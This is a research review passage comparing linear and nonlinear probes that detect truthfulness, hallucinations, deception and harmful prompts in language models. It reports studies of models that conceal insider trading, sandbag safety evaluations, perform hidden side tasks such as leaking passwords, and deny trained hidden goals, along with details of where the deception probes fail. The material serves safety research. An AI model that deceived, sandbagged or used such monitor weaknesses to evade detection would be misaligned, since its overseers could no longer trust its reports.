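Medical questions leave more room for improvement. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) took 500 US medical licensing questions from the MedQA dataset and paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain words, clinical shorthand and casual internet language. Each prompt asked the model whether the answer was medically correct, yes or no. The probes read the activation at the question's last token in four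 models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The label is again truth in the world, here whether the supplied answer is medically correct.

The linear probe was logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which grows with the squares of the weights. The MLP probe had 128 hidden units, its own L2 penalty, and early stopping, which ended training when the score on a held-out tenth of the training data stopped improving. Mishra and colleagues trained both probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions. They compared the probes at the layer where the linear probe did best on textbook prose, which gives the linear probe a small advantage.

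On the 100 questions kept out of training, the MLP probe's AUROC was on average 0.037 higher than the linear probe's. The linear probe averaged 0.775 on the textbook versions of these questions, well below the maximum of 1.

The breakdown by writing style comes from an earlier protocol. It tested the patient, clinical and casual versions of all 500 questions, including the 400 whose textbook versions the probes had trained on. Under that protocol the average gain was 0.023:

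| Writing style | Linear probe | MLP probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.807 | 0.027 |
| Patient | 0.755 | 0.766 | 0.011 |
| Clinical notes | 0.704 | 0.743 | 0.039 |
| Casual | 0.723 | 0.738 | 0.015 |

Mishra and colleagues also compared the two probes' 95% confidence intervals for each of the 16 combinations of model and style, apparently under the earlier protocol too. The intervals overlapped in all but one combination, Llama-3-8B on clinical notes, where the gain was 0.059.

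Mishra and colleagues conclude from this that a nonlinear classifier extracts no meaningful additional signal, but the intervals are too wide to support that conclusion. On the held-out questions, the interval around a single linear score is about 0.12 wide, so a real gain of 0.037 would be too small to detect in any one combination. They acknowledge that overlapping intervals do not show that two conditions are equal. Since both probes score the same statements, an interval for the difference between them would be a more sensitive test than two separate intervals.

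Difference of means, another linear probe, achieved much of the MLP probe's advantage on clinical notes, which is a better reason to doubt that the gain comes from a curved boundary. The MLP probe gained most on this style, where logistic regression did worst. On held-out questions in the same style, difference of means beat logistic regression by 0.070, nearly twice the MLP probe's average gain over all styles. Under the earlier protocol, difference of means averaged 0.731 on clinical notes, even though Mishra and colleagues had fixed its layer using textbook prose. The MLP probe averaged 0.743.

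The yes-or-no question may also favour linear probes in general. A language model computes the score of each possible next token as a weighted sum of the entries of its final, rescaled activation, so its answer must be linearly readable from that activation. On the two larger models, the probability of "Yes" ranked the answers about as well as the linear probe did.

### When the label combines two facts

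*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) found that the MLP probe did worse than the linear ones. The study gave a model a claim about politics, science, geography, films or corporate lobbying, sometimes with a passage of context, and told the model whether to answer "Yes" or "No". The label records whether the dictated answer was true according to the dataset, not what the model believes or would have said without the instruction. The probes read the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model wrote anything, at every layer of four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

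Adarsh and colleagues found that logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were the most accurate probes, and that the MLP probe was less accurate. They plot the accuracies as curves without giving figures for the gap. They don't state the size of the MLP probe or how they regularized any of the probes, so poor training could explain the MLP probe's lower accuracy.

A dictated answer is true if it is "Yes" to a true claim or "No" to a false one, the same structure as the correct replies in the earlier conversation example. If the activations represented the claim's truth and the dictated answer only separately, the MLP probe should therefore have had a large advantage over the linear probe.

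The MLP probe did not outperform the linear probe, which suggests that the models had already combined the two facts. But the activations might instead contain little information about whether the claim is true, in which case neither probe could do well. Or, if most claims in the dataset are true, "Yes" alone predicts the label fairly well, and a linear probe can detect it even if the models have not combined the two facts.

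### Why a shift in the average may be enough

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) offers a reason why more flexible probes add so little. In three models of about 7 billion parameters and three datasets of paired examples, hallucinated and correct examples differed mainly by a shift in their average activation. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty reached an AUROC of 0.952 and did at least as well as twelve alternative designs.

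A classifier that used only one dimension did worse than one that used all of them. Linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the difference of means for covariance, closed about 73% of that gap with a linear boundary, so most of the gap is not evidence of a more complicated boundary. Lee and colleagues used a version with shrinkage, which stabilises the covariance estimate when the activation has many entries and there are few examples. They conclude that the apparent benefit of complex probes mostly reflects the difficulty of estimating the covariance.

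Lee and colleagues also report that detection fell to chance when they removed the direction of the shift. This is almost inevitable for a linear probe, because logistic regression finds no direction that separates the two classes once they have the same average activation. The result is evidence against a curved boundary only if nonlinear probes also fail after the removal.

### The correctness of a model's own answers

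When a model writes its own answers, the researcher cannot fix the balance between right and wrong ones. This matters a great deal in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026), where Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B answered questions about short passages in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. A procedure generated the Hinglish by replacing some of the nouns, verbs and other content words in the Hindi texts with English translations from a dictionary.

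Singh labelled an answer faithful if its word-overlap F1 score against a reference answer was at least 0.5, and hallucinated otherwise. This label only roughly measures whether the model's own answer is correct, because a correct answer in different words can count as a hallucination.

The linear probe was logistic regression on rescaled activations, with extra weight on the rarer class. The MLP probe had one hidden layer of 64 units, and Singh does not state how it was regularized. The probes read either the last token of the prompt or the last token of the answer. Singh trained the linear probe at every layer, chose the layer with the highest AUROC, and trained the MLP probe at that layer. The scores are averages over three rounds, each tested on a different third of the answers.

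| Model and language | Faithful answers | Linear, before answer | MLP, before answer | Linear, after answer | MLP, after answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 86.4% | 0.769 | 0.770 | 0.811 | 0.818 |
| Llama, Hindi | 24.2% | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Llama, Hinglish | 24.4% | 0.932 | 0.934 | 0.949 | 0.955 |
| Mistral, English | 60.9% | 0.755 | 0.785 | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Mistral, Hindi | under 1% | 0.947 | 0.890 | 0.990 | 0.982 |
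| Mistral, Hinglish | under 1% | 0.893 | 0.699 | 0.977 | 0.966 |
| Qwen, English | 81.5% | 0.771 | 0.779 | 0.837 | 0.850 |
| Qwen, Hindi | 3.3% | 0.968 | 0.965 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Qwen, Hinglish | 5.9% | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.981 | 0.977 |

The MLP probe is ahead in 10 of the 18 comparisons, by at most 0.030, and behind in the other eight, by up to 0.194. It is ahead whenever the rarer class makes up at least 13.6% of the answers and behind whenever that share is 5.9% or less.

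Singh attributes the large losses to overfitting on the rarer class. The scores are also very uncertain in these cases. Mistral gave only 17 faithful answers to 2,242 Hindi questions. Each accounts for roughly a seventeenth of the AUROC, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the score by about 0.06. That is as large as the MLP probe's whole deficit for Mistral in Hindi before the answer. The drop from 0.893 to 0.699 in Hinglish is equivalent to moving three or four answers from top to bottom.

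The choice of layer adds to the problem because, with so few faithful answers, the best of Mistral's 33 sets of activations (one from each layer and one from before the first) will score highest partly by luck. That luck raises the linear probe's score but not the MLP probe's.

In the ten comparisons with a reasonable number of examples of both classes, the MLP probe's AUROC was on average 0.008 higher than the linear probe's. The average gain was 0.011 in the six English comparisons, where the linear probe had the most room to improve. Reading the activation after the answer instead of before it helped much more in English, raising the linear probe's AUROC by 0.042 to 0.139.

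### How large a gain the evidence supports

The evidence covers only a few kinds of nonlinear probe. A short literature search found no study that tested a kernel probe on truth data. Bao and colleagues and Adarsh and colleagues trained linear support vector machines, and White and colleagues used kernel probes to study grammar. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an MLP probe in place of a linear one, but to flag individual hallucinated tokens rather than to judge whole statements. Most of the figures also come from test statements that resemble the training statements, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that rewording statements can make true and false ones harder to separate.

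With enough examples of both classes, an MLP probe seems to score between 0 and about 0.04 AUROC higher than a linear probe. The average gain was 0.003 on Aiersilan's two harder datasets, 0.011 on Singh's English questions and 0.037 on the held-out medical questions.

The highest figure comes from 100 test questions, and part of it may reflect a weakness of logistic regression on clinical notes. It is therefore more reasonable to expect a gain of around 0.01 for models of this size. For larger models, the only evidence is from Bao and colleagues, who found that the probes differed negligibly on Llama-3.1-70B. None of these studies gives a reason to expect any gain when one class has a few dozen examples or fewer.

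## Linear and more expressive probes for deception

Most work on deception probes starts with a linear probe. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct simple factual statements as if the model had written them, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They then trained a logistic regression probe on the activations to tell the two cases apart. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues build on this method but leave out the last five tokens of every statement so that the probe cannot detect whether the statement is true.

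Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested their probe on longer scenarios, in which the model concealed insider trading, deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations or lied as part of a role-play. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. It caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies at a threshold that flagged 1% of replies in ordinary chats.

Those chats had nothing to do with deception, so the false-positive rate may be higher on other text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that the probe also fires on text that is merely about deception, and Natarajan and colleagues found that it flags harmless fiction.

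The recall figures are also less reliable than the AUROC. Cooney and colleagues replicated the work and found that the released code set its threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary chats. The method as described uses the 99th percentile of whole replies' average scores. Correcting this lowered recall on the role-play test from 96% to 73.2% but did not affect AUROC.

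### Testing on unfamiliar kinds of lies

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether more expressive probes cope better with lies unlike those in their training data. They took four test sets from *Liars' Bench* (2025), a collection by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues:

- In the convincing game, the model has to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
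- In gender secret, a model fine-tuned to assume the user's gender denies knowing it.
- In harmful multiple choice, the model picks an answer it believes is wrong because the question comes up in a harmful context, such as making a biological weapon.
- In denied knowledge, the model says it does not know how to perform a hazardous task when it does.

The training data combined the benchmark's examples with 1,000 from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. Moustafa and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe, a quadratic probe (the degree-2 version of the truncated polynomial classifier) and a two-direction probe that follows Bürger and colleagues in separating truth from polarity. They also trained a new linear probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. The table gives AUROC for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, first at a layer 20% of the way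 through the model and then at 66%.

| Test set | Logistic regression | Quadratic | Two-direction | Linear, trained within the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.73, 0.80 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.41, 0.61 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harmful multiple choice | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.52, 0.38 | 0.64, 0.32 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Denied knowledge | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.16, 0.12 | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.94, 0.95 |
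| Average | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.93 |

The quadratic probe beat logistic regression in three of the eight comparisons, but both probes scored below 0.5 in all three, so the quadratic probe's higher scores only mean that its rankings were less reversed.

The averages are near 0.5, the chance level, because the probes rank one kind of lie fairly well and another in reverse. On denied knowledge, multiplying the logistic regression scores by −1 would raise AUROC from 0.13 to 0.87. But a user would need labelled examples of the new lies to know the sign was wrong.

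Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. The probe may also have partly learned to detect bad behaviour in general. Denying knowledge of a dangerous procedure resembles what a well-behaved assistant does, whereas an honest answer would help with something harmful.

As with negated statements, a nonlinear probe could learn to handle such a reversal only if its training data included examples of it.

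The probe with the within-set score of 0.93 uses activations from after the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?", with "No" already filled in as the answer, rather than activations from the reply itself. Moustafa and colleagues trained another linear probe on the same kind of follow-up activations, but from the original training data, and it averaged only 0.41. Since both probes are linear and use similar activations, the difference in scores is mostly due to the training data.

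Some of the within-set success may still come from shortcuts. Every lie in the denied-knowledge set is a denial, so a probe trained on half of that set could score well just by recognising denials.

The lower within-set scores on harmful multiple choice may be partly due to bad labels. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the Llama-3.3-70B version of this set, and its labels differed from the originals for 34% of lies and 13% of honest answers.

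On Gemma-2-27B, the quadratic probe did outperform logistic regression, with an average AUROC of 0.54 against 0.49. These averages include results from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activation as 131,072 features, most of them zero. On the ordinary activations, almost all of the gain comes from the denied knowledge set, where AUROC rose from 0.35 with logistic regression to 0.54 with the quadratic probe. Logistic regression therefore tended to rank the examples in that set in the wrong order, while the quadratic probe's ranking was close to chance. On the other three sets, the two probes differed by at most 0.03.

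Moustafa and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and 20 passes over the data throughout, and did no significance tests. Better tuning might have improved the quadratic probe, but it is unlikely to have helped the probe detect types of lies that were missing from its training data.

### One deception probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues argue that deception is several different things and that each needs its own probe. To find out which training choices most affect a probe's performance, they trained 2,000 linear probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pair, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

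They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffs, white lies and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. A probe trained with the original instructions averaged 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 types for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

This last figure is too optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues used the test labels to choose the probes. In a fairer check, they used one half of a dataset to choose a probe and the other half to rank all 16 probes. The chosen probe came first in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. They also generated a test set for each type of deception, and the probe trained for that type beat the original one on 12 of the 16 test sets. So matching the probe to the type of deception helps, though probably by less than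 0.108.

The instructions used to train a probe can change which answers it flags. In one example, a prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The original probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions to tell overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may flag the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

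All of these probes are linear. For each of ten datasets, Natarajan and colleagues trained a linear probe on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%. AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A nonlinear probe could raise AUROC by at most 0.007 on those nine, so needing several probes is not evidence that any of them should be nonlinear.

The targeted instructions have not helped in every test. Cooney and colleagues trained probes on 31 models with Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data and tested the probes on lies the models told under a wide range of prompts. Median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 with the original data to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose on some models, such as Qwen3.6-27B (from 0.84 to 0.92), and fell on others, such as Qwen3.5-27B (from 0.95 to 0.82).

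In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested more directly how models encode deception, using Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar considered whether deception occupies a single direction, a subspace with several dimensions, or a cone, which contains every positive combination of a set of directions. Kumar also considered whether deception probes merely detect the model's uncertainty, but found little support for this explanation. Removing the part of the signal that uncertainty predicts changed AUROC by at most 0.004.

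A single direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, so Kumar rejects that hypothesis. No subspace passed the test for statistical significance either, but probes with at least five dimensions recovered the signal. Kumar interprets this to mean that deception is spread over many features, each too weak to pass the test alone.

A linear boundary may still be enough for detection. A linear probe combines all its inputs into one direction, and Kumar's linear probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, so some direction separates the classes in that data even if one particular direction fails. A linear probe can also work when the relevant directions form a cone. If they all point at least partly the same way, a weighted sum along that shared direction is positive for all of them.

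The linear probes' scores fell sharply when Kumar changed the style of the text. Linear probes trained on text in several styles averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen, so broader training data fixed the problem without a different type of probe.

Restricting a linear probe can also improve its transfer to new datasets. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three held-out deception datasets. When a probe could use only a small subset of the principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, it did nearly as well on the new datasets as probes trained on them directly. It is hard to know which components to keep, but a language model given the most and least activating examples for each component could identify some of the useful ones.

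### FIBS and probes that read more of the model

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to train one general probe on a much larger and more varied dataset called FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings). It contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, which differ in topic or type of conversation. Half contain a knowing falsehood, meaning a statement the model believes is false. This definition excludes statements that are true but misleading. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, asks whether probes trained to detect falsehood miss this kind of deception.

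About three quarters of the transcripts in FIBS take a conversation from an existing dataset and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by an honest or dishonest answer. The earlier conversation shows whether the answer is a lie, so the same label works for any competent model. Hollinsworth and colleagues call such lies contextual falsehoods. Labelling an introspective falsehood requires knowing more about the model, such as whether it has the hidden goal it denies. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels in FIBS are wrong.

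They compared four probes, all of which use activations from six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the model:

- The linear probe is a logistic regression on one token. Hollinsworth and colleagues train a separate one for each layer and average the six scores.
- The MLP probe works in the same way but has 256 hidden units at each layer. Comparing it with the linear probe tests the effect of capacity, because the input is the same.
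- The covariance probe reads every token in the final question and answer. At each token it joins the activations from all six layers and compresses them to 64 numbers. It then uses the averages of these numbers across tokens and 256 learned features that depend on how they vary together.
- The axial probe is a small transformer with four blocks. Each block uses attention first across the tokens of the final question and answer, and then across the six layers.

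The covariance and axial probes read more tokens than the other two probes and combine layers before producing a score. Their decision boundaries can also be curved. None of the four probes has this wider input span and a purely linear score, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of span.

The main test was SHADE-Arena, in which a model acts as an agent with tools. In half of the episodes, its instructions also contain a hidden side task that the user did not ask for. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues add the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fill in the answers "No." and "Yes." in turn. The final score is the probe's score for "No." minus its score for "Yes.", which cancels any tendency to give a whole transcript a high score. Even the wide-span probes read only the added question and its one-word answer here, so any information about earlier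 actions has to reach those tokens through the model's attention.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested nine models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi families. All four probes did much worse on the smallest Qwen and Nemotron models. On the larger models their AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other, with one exception, Kimi K3:

| Probe on Kimi K3 | Tokens read | Trained parameters | AUROC on SHADE-Arena |
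|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | one | 43,014 | 0.89 |
| MLP | one | 11,013,126 | 0.94 |
| Covariance | whole final exchange | 5,538,177 | 0.98 |
| Axial | whole final exchange | 8,134,401 | 0.98 |

On Kimi K3, using a higher-capacity probe on a single token added 0.05, and the wide-span designs added a further 0.04. The second gain is not due to more parameters, since the covariance probe has about half as many as the MLP probe.

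The gap for Kimi K3 was at least as large on BashArena, a set of system-administration tasks with side tasks such as leaking passwords or disabling a firewall. The wide-span probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 with each of three follow-up questions, while the linear and MLP probes scored 0.73 to 0.85. Unlike the other models' activations, Kimi K3's still carry the reasoning from earlier turns. This does not seem to explain the gap, because keeping that reasoning for Nemotron-3 did not make the wide-span probes outperform the others.

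Part of the gap on Kimi K3 may come from tuning. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the training settings on Qwen3.5-397B and reused them for every model. On Kimi K3, these settings ranked first or second for the other probes but only sixth of 32 for the MLP probe. Better settings would have raised the MLP probe's average AUROC on held-out FIBS transcripts from 0.917 to 0.946, compared with 0.923 for the linear probe. The linear and MLP probes also did best at the highest learning rate tried, and Hollinsworth and colleagues expect that a wider search would have improved both.

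The wording of the question affects probe performance about as much as the MLP's hidden layer does. In SHADE-Arena, asking about a "hidden side task" changed the linear probe's AUROC on Kimi K3 by 0.06.

More expressive probes have a clearer advantage on transcripts similar to their training data. On held-out FIBS transcripts from the three largest models, the covariance and axial probes scored at least 0.997, while the single-layer linear probes averaged 0.92 to 0.97 and the single-layer MLP probes 0.92 to 0.98. Little of this advantage carried over to SHADE-Arena for Qwen3.5-397B or Nemotron-3 Ultra.

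At a 1% false-positive rate on SHADE-Arena, the covariance probe detected the most side-task steps of the four probes on two of the three largest models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. The linear probe detected the most on the third, Nemotron-3 Ultra.

The probes can differ more when the threshold is set in advance. In another test, Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes with false official positions. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But with a threshold that flagged 5% of honest FIBS transcripts, the linear probe caught 17% of Kimi K3's deceptive answers and the MLP probe caught 43%, while the two wide-span probes caught all of them without flagging any honest answers. A user with labelled political answers could reset the linear probe's threshold, but a monitor may have to work without them.

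The wide-span probes also did better when a model concealed its use of a hint. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose exam questions that a model answered the same way all ten times. They then added a misleading answer key and kept the replies that followed the key without mentioning it. Next, they asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key. With the reasoning removed and the threshold again set on FIBS, the linear and MLP probes caught at most 42% of the lies on any model. On the larger models, the axial probe caught 53% to 97%, with a false-positive rate of at most 7%.

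### What more training data adds

To measure the effect of dataset size, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the four probes on samples of 3,000 to 39,000 transcripts and on all 152,980 that they had not set aside for validation or other checks. The last step, from 39,000 to the full set, changed AUROC on SHADE-Arena as follows:

| Probe | Qwen3.5-397B | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
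| Linear | +0.003 | +0.007 | +0.004 |
| MLP | +0.006 | +0.175 | +0.005 |
| Covariance | +0.007 | +0.002 | +0.0005 |
| Axial | +0.010 | +0.026 | +0.004 |

Every probe improved with nearly four times as much data, and in nine of the twelve cases the 95% confidence interval for the gain excluded zero. The gains on this test were small, at most 0.010, except for the MLP and axial probes on Kimi K3.

The MLP probe's gain on Kimi K3 is much larger than its final lead of 0.05 over the linear probe, so with 39,000 transcripts it would probably have been well behind. Someone running a study of that size might have concluded that the extra capacity hurt performance. However, the figure for 39,000 transcripts comes from one sample and one training run, so it may reflect a bad run.

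Hollinsworth and colleagues also varied the number of families on Qwen3.5-397B while keeping the number of transcripts fixed. With 39,000 transcripts, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. With 6,000 transcripts, using more families helped more, mainly when compared with using only one.

By contrast, when Moustafa and colleagues trained logistic regression on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations together, the mixture was not the best training set for any of their four tests. But they used only 1,000 DolusChat examples, and FIBS adds a question about honesty to most of its conversations, which may make the activations for different lies more similar.

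### Denials of a hidden goal

A false denial of a hidden goal is a harder test, because the same words can be honest from one model and a lie from another. Researchers study such denials with model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 of them from Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B. One type invents citations when answering questions about AI safety, and another gives wrong answers to maths questions in English but not in other languages. The models reason openly about their hidden behaviour but deny it in their replies. Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies where the reasoning showed that the model knew about the behaviour.

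A probe trained with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52 on these denials, down from 0.85 when models were prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues' Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation where the model answers yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?". Its median was 0.65 on the denials, down from 0.81 when models were prompted to lie. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the denials, but the way the lies were selected favours this method.

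A linear boundary is unlikely to be the main cause of the failure, because Cooney and colleagues searched over layers and three kinds of classifier, including an MLP, for each probe. However, they chose the layer and classifier using prompted lies, so they might have rejected an MLP suited to the trained lies.

The threshold explains some of the drop. Both probes still had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so they ranked lies above honest replies more often than would be expected from a balanced accuracy of 0.52. Fine-tuning also seems to affect the Did-You-Lie probe. Its balanced accuracy was 0.85 on an ordinary model prompted to conceal the user's gender, well above its score on models fine-tuned to do the same.

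Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained much better results on seven of the Qwen3.6-27B model organisms and one of their own. They removed the written reasoning, asked "Did you respond truthfully?", and compared false denials of a model's own goal with honest denials of other goals. They trained separate probes on FIBS for each organism. The last column of the table uses the model's log-probability of answering that it was untruthful, minus that of answering that it was truthful, instead of a probe.

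| Hidden behaviour | Linear | MLP | Covariance | Axial | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects requests that harm animals | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
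| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Promotes a fictional cloud provider | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Neither capacity nor span changes the medians much. The MLP probe beats the linear probe on two organisms, ties on three and loses on three by at most 0.10.

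Self-report does as well as any of the probes, with a median of 91.3% against 90.8% for the axial probe. At a 2% false-positive rate, they catch a median of 39% and 40% of lies, respectively. A model can therefore output a claim that it was truthful while still giving "No" a higher probability after a lie than after an honest reply. The probes use activations at the same answer, so they may be detecting largely the same tendency. On these denials, training a probe on 163,016 transcripts gave little advantage over reading two probabilities that the model already computes.

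In this test, lies and honest denials also concern different goals, so a probe might separate them partly by topic. The eighth organism provides a control because it promotes the fictional provider only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, and behaves normally with free-tier users. For enterprise customers, the axial probe separated false denials from honest replies about other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. For free-tier users, where the same denial is true, AUROC fell to 0.745, and a threshold that caught 94% of the enterprise lies flagged only 2% of these denials. The probe therefore responds to more than the topic, although 0.745 is still well above chance. The other seven organisms have no such control.

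All the probes performed poorly on the organism that underperforms at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone simply asks about one. When they added a preceding turn in which the organism answered a maths question wrongly, the axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the added turn also gives the probe extra evidence in the conversation itself.

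In their reply to Cooney and colleagues, Hollinsworth and colleagues compare the two methods on the seven shared types of organism, this time keeping the written reasoning and adding no follow-up question for their own axial probe. The median AUROC was 0.94 for the axial probe and 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The axial probe did better on every type except the maths organism, where it scored 0.70 against about 0.74. The comparison is only approximate because the studies used different questions and Cooney and colleagues' figures average over two base models.

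Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS had medians from 0.74 to 0.86 across the four deeper layers. The best one closed more than half of the gap between the two methods, although Hollinsworth and colleagues identified that layer using the test results. The remaining 0.09 may not be due to the axial probe's flexibility. With the follow-up question included and scores averaged over six layers, the linear probe's median was 0.90, only 0.01 below the axial probe's.

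## Linear and nonlinear probes for harmful requests

Oldfield and colleagues ran the most carefully matched comparison of probes for harmful requests. They used WildGuardMix, a dataset with about 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, each labelled harmful or harmless. Many of the prompts are adversarial, meaning they are worded to get past a model's safeguards. They averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens, then used these averages to train a linear probe, an MLP probe and their truncated polynomial classifier, which adds powers of learned projections to a linear score. They repeated this with five random seeds at two layers in each of four models.

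On Gemma-3-27B, the MLP and polynomial probes each have about 1.38 million weights, so a difference in their scores is not due to size. The linear probe has 5,377 weights. Oldfield and colleagues tried six regularization strengths for the linear probe and 27 combinations of settings for the others. The table gives average F1 scores, as percentages, for whichever of the two layers did better on validation data.

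| Model | Linear, validation | MLP, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | MLP, test | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.83 | 98.31 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.77 | 97.57 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 98.21 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.10 | 97.12 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

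The polynomial probe has the highest test score of the three on every model, but it beats the linear probe by only 0.04 to 1.35 points. The MLP probe scores about 0.5 points higher than the linear probe on average, but slightly lower on Qwen3-30B.

These differences amount to only a few prompts. If half of the test prompts are harmful and a probe makes equally many errors of each kind, one F1 point is 17 prompts out of 1,700. The five seeds show how much the scores vary with training, but not how much they would vary with different test prompts. The gaps between the MLP and the polynomial are all below 0.8 points and could easily reverse on a new test set.

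All three probes lose far more between validation and test, between 9.5 and 13.4 points. The validation prompts are a random fifth of the training set, while the test prompts form a separate set, so the two probably differ in kind. More flexible probes did not generalize better to the test prompts. On Qwen3-30B, the polynomial probe beat the linear one by 1.85 points in validation but by only 0.04 on the test, so nearly all the gain from its extra terms was specific to the training data.

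### How much depends on the layer

For Llama-3.2-3B, the main comparison considered only layers 16 and 20. Oldfield and colleagues also trained both probes at earlier layers, with these test scores:

| Layer | Linear | Polynomial | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84.47 | 84.42 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 84.49 | 84.77 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 84.62 | 84.78 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 83.18 | 84.48 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 82.79 | 83.83 | 1.04 |

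A linear probe at layer 12 does slightly better than a polynomial probe at layer 16. Both types of probe have their best validation scores at layer 12. Choosing among all these layers by validation score would therefore give the polynomial probe a gain of 0.16 points over the linear one, instead of the 1.24 in the main comparison. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same procedure gives a gain of 0.39 points.

Gemma-3-27B shows a similar pattern. The polynomial probe beats the linear probe by 0.83 points at layer 32 and by 1.64 at layer 40, and the gap grows mainly because the linear probe is worse at layer 40. In these models, the nonlinear terms seem to recover information at later layers that a linear probe can read at earlier ones. Trying more layers gets most of the same gain with less compute.

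### Particular harms and other datasets

Gains on some kinds of request were larger than the average. On Gemma at layer 40, the full polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe in two categories: private information about individuals, and social stereotypes and discrimination. In some categories it also beat an early-exit MLP, which has an output after each hidden layer, by up to 6 points. These are the largest gains among many categories, at a layer that does not suit the linear probe. In a category with 100 test prompts, a gain of 10 points would mean ten more prompts classified correctly.

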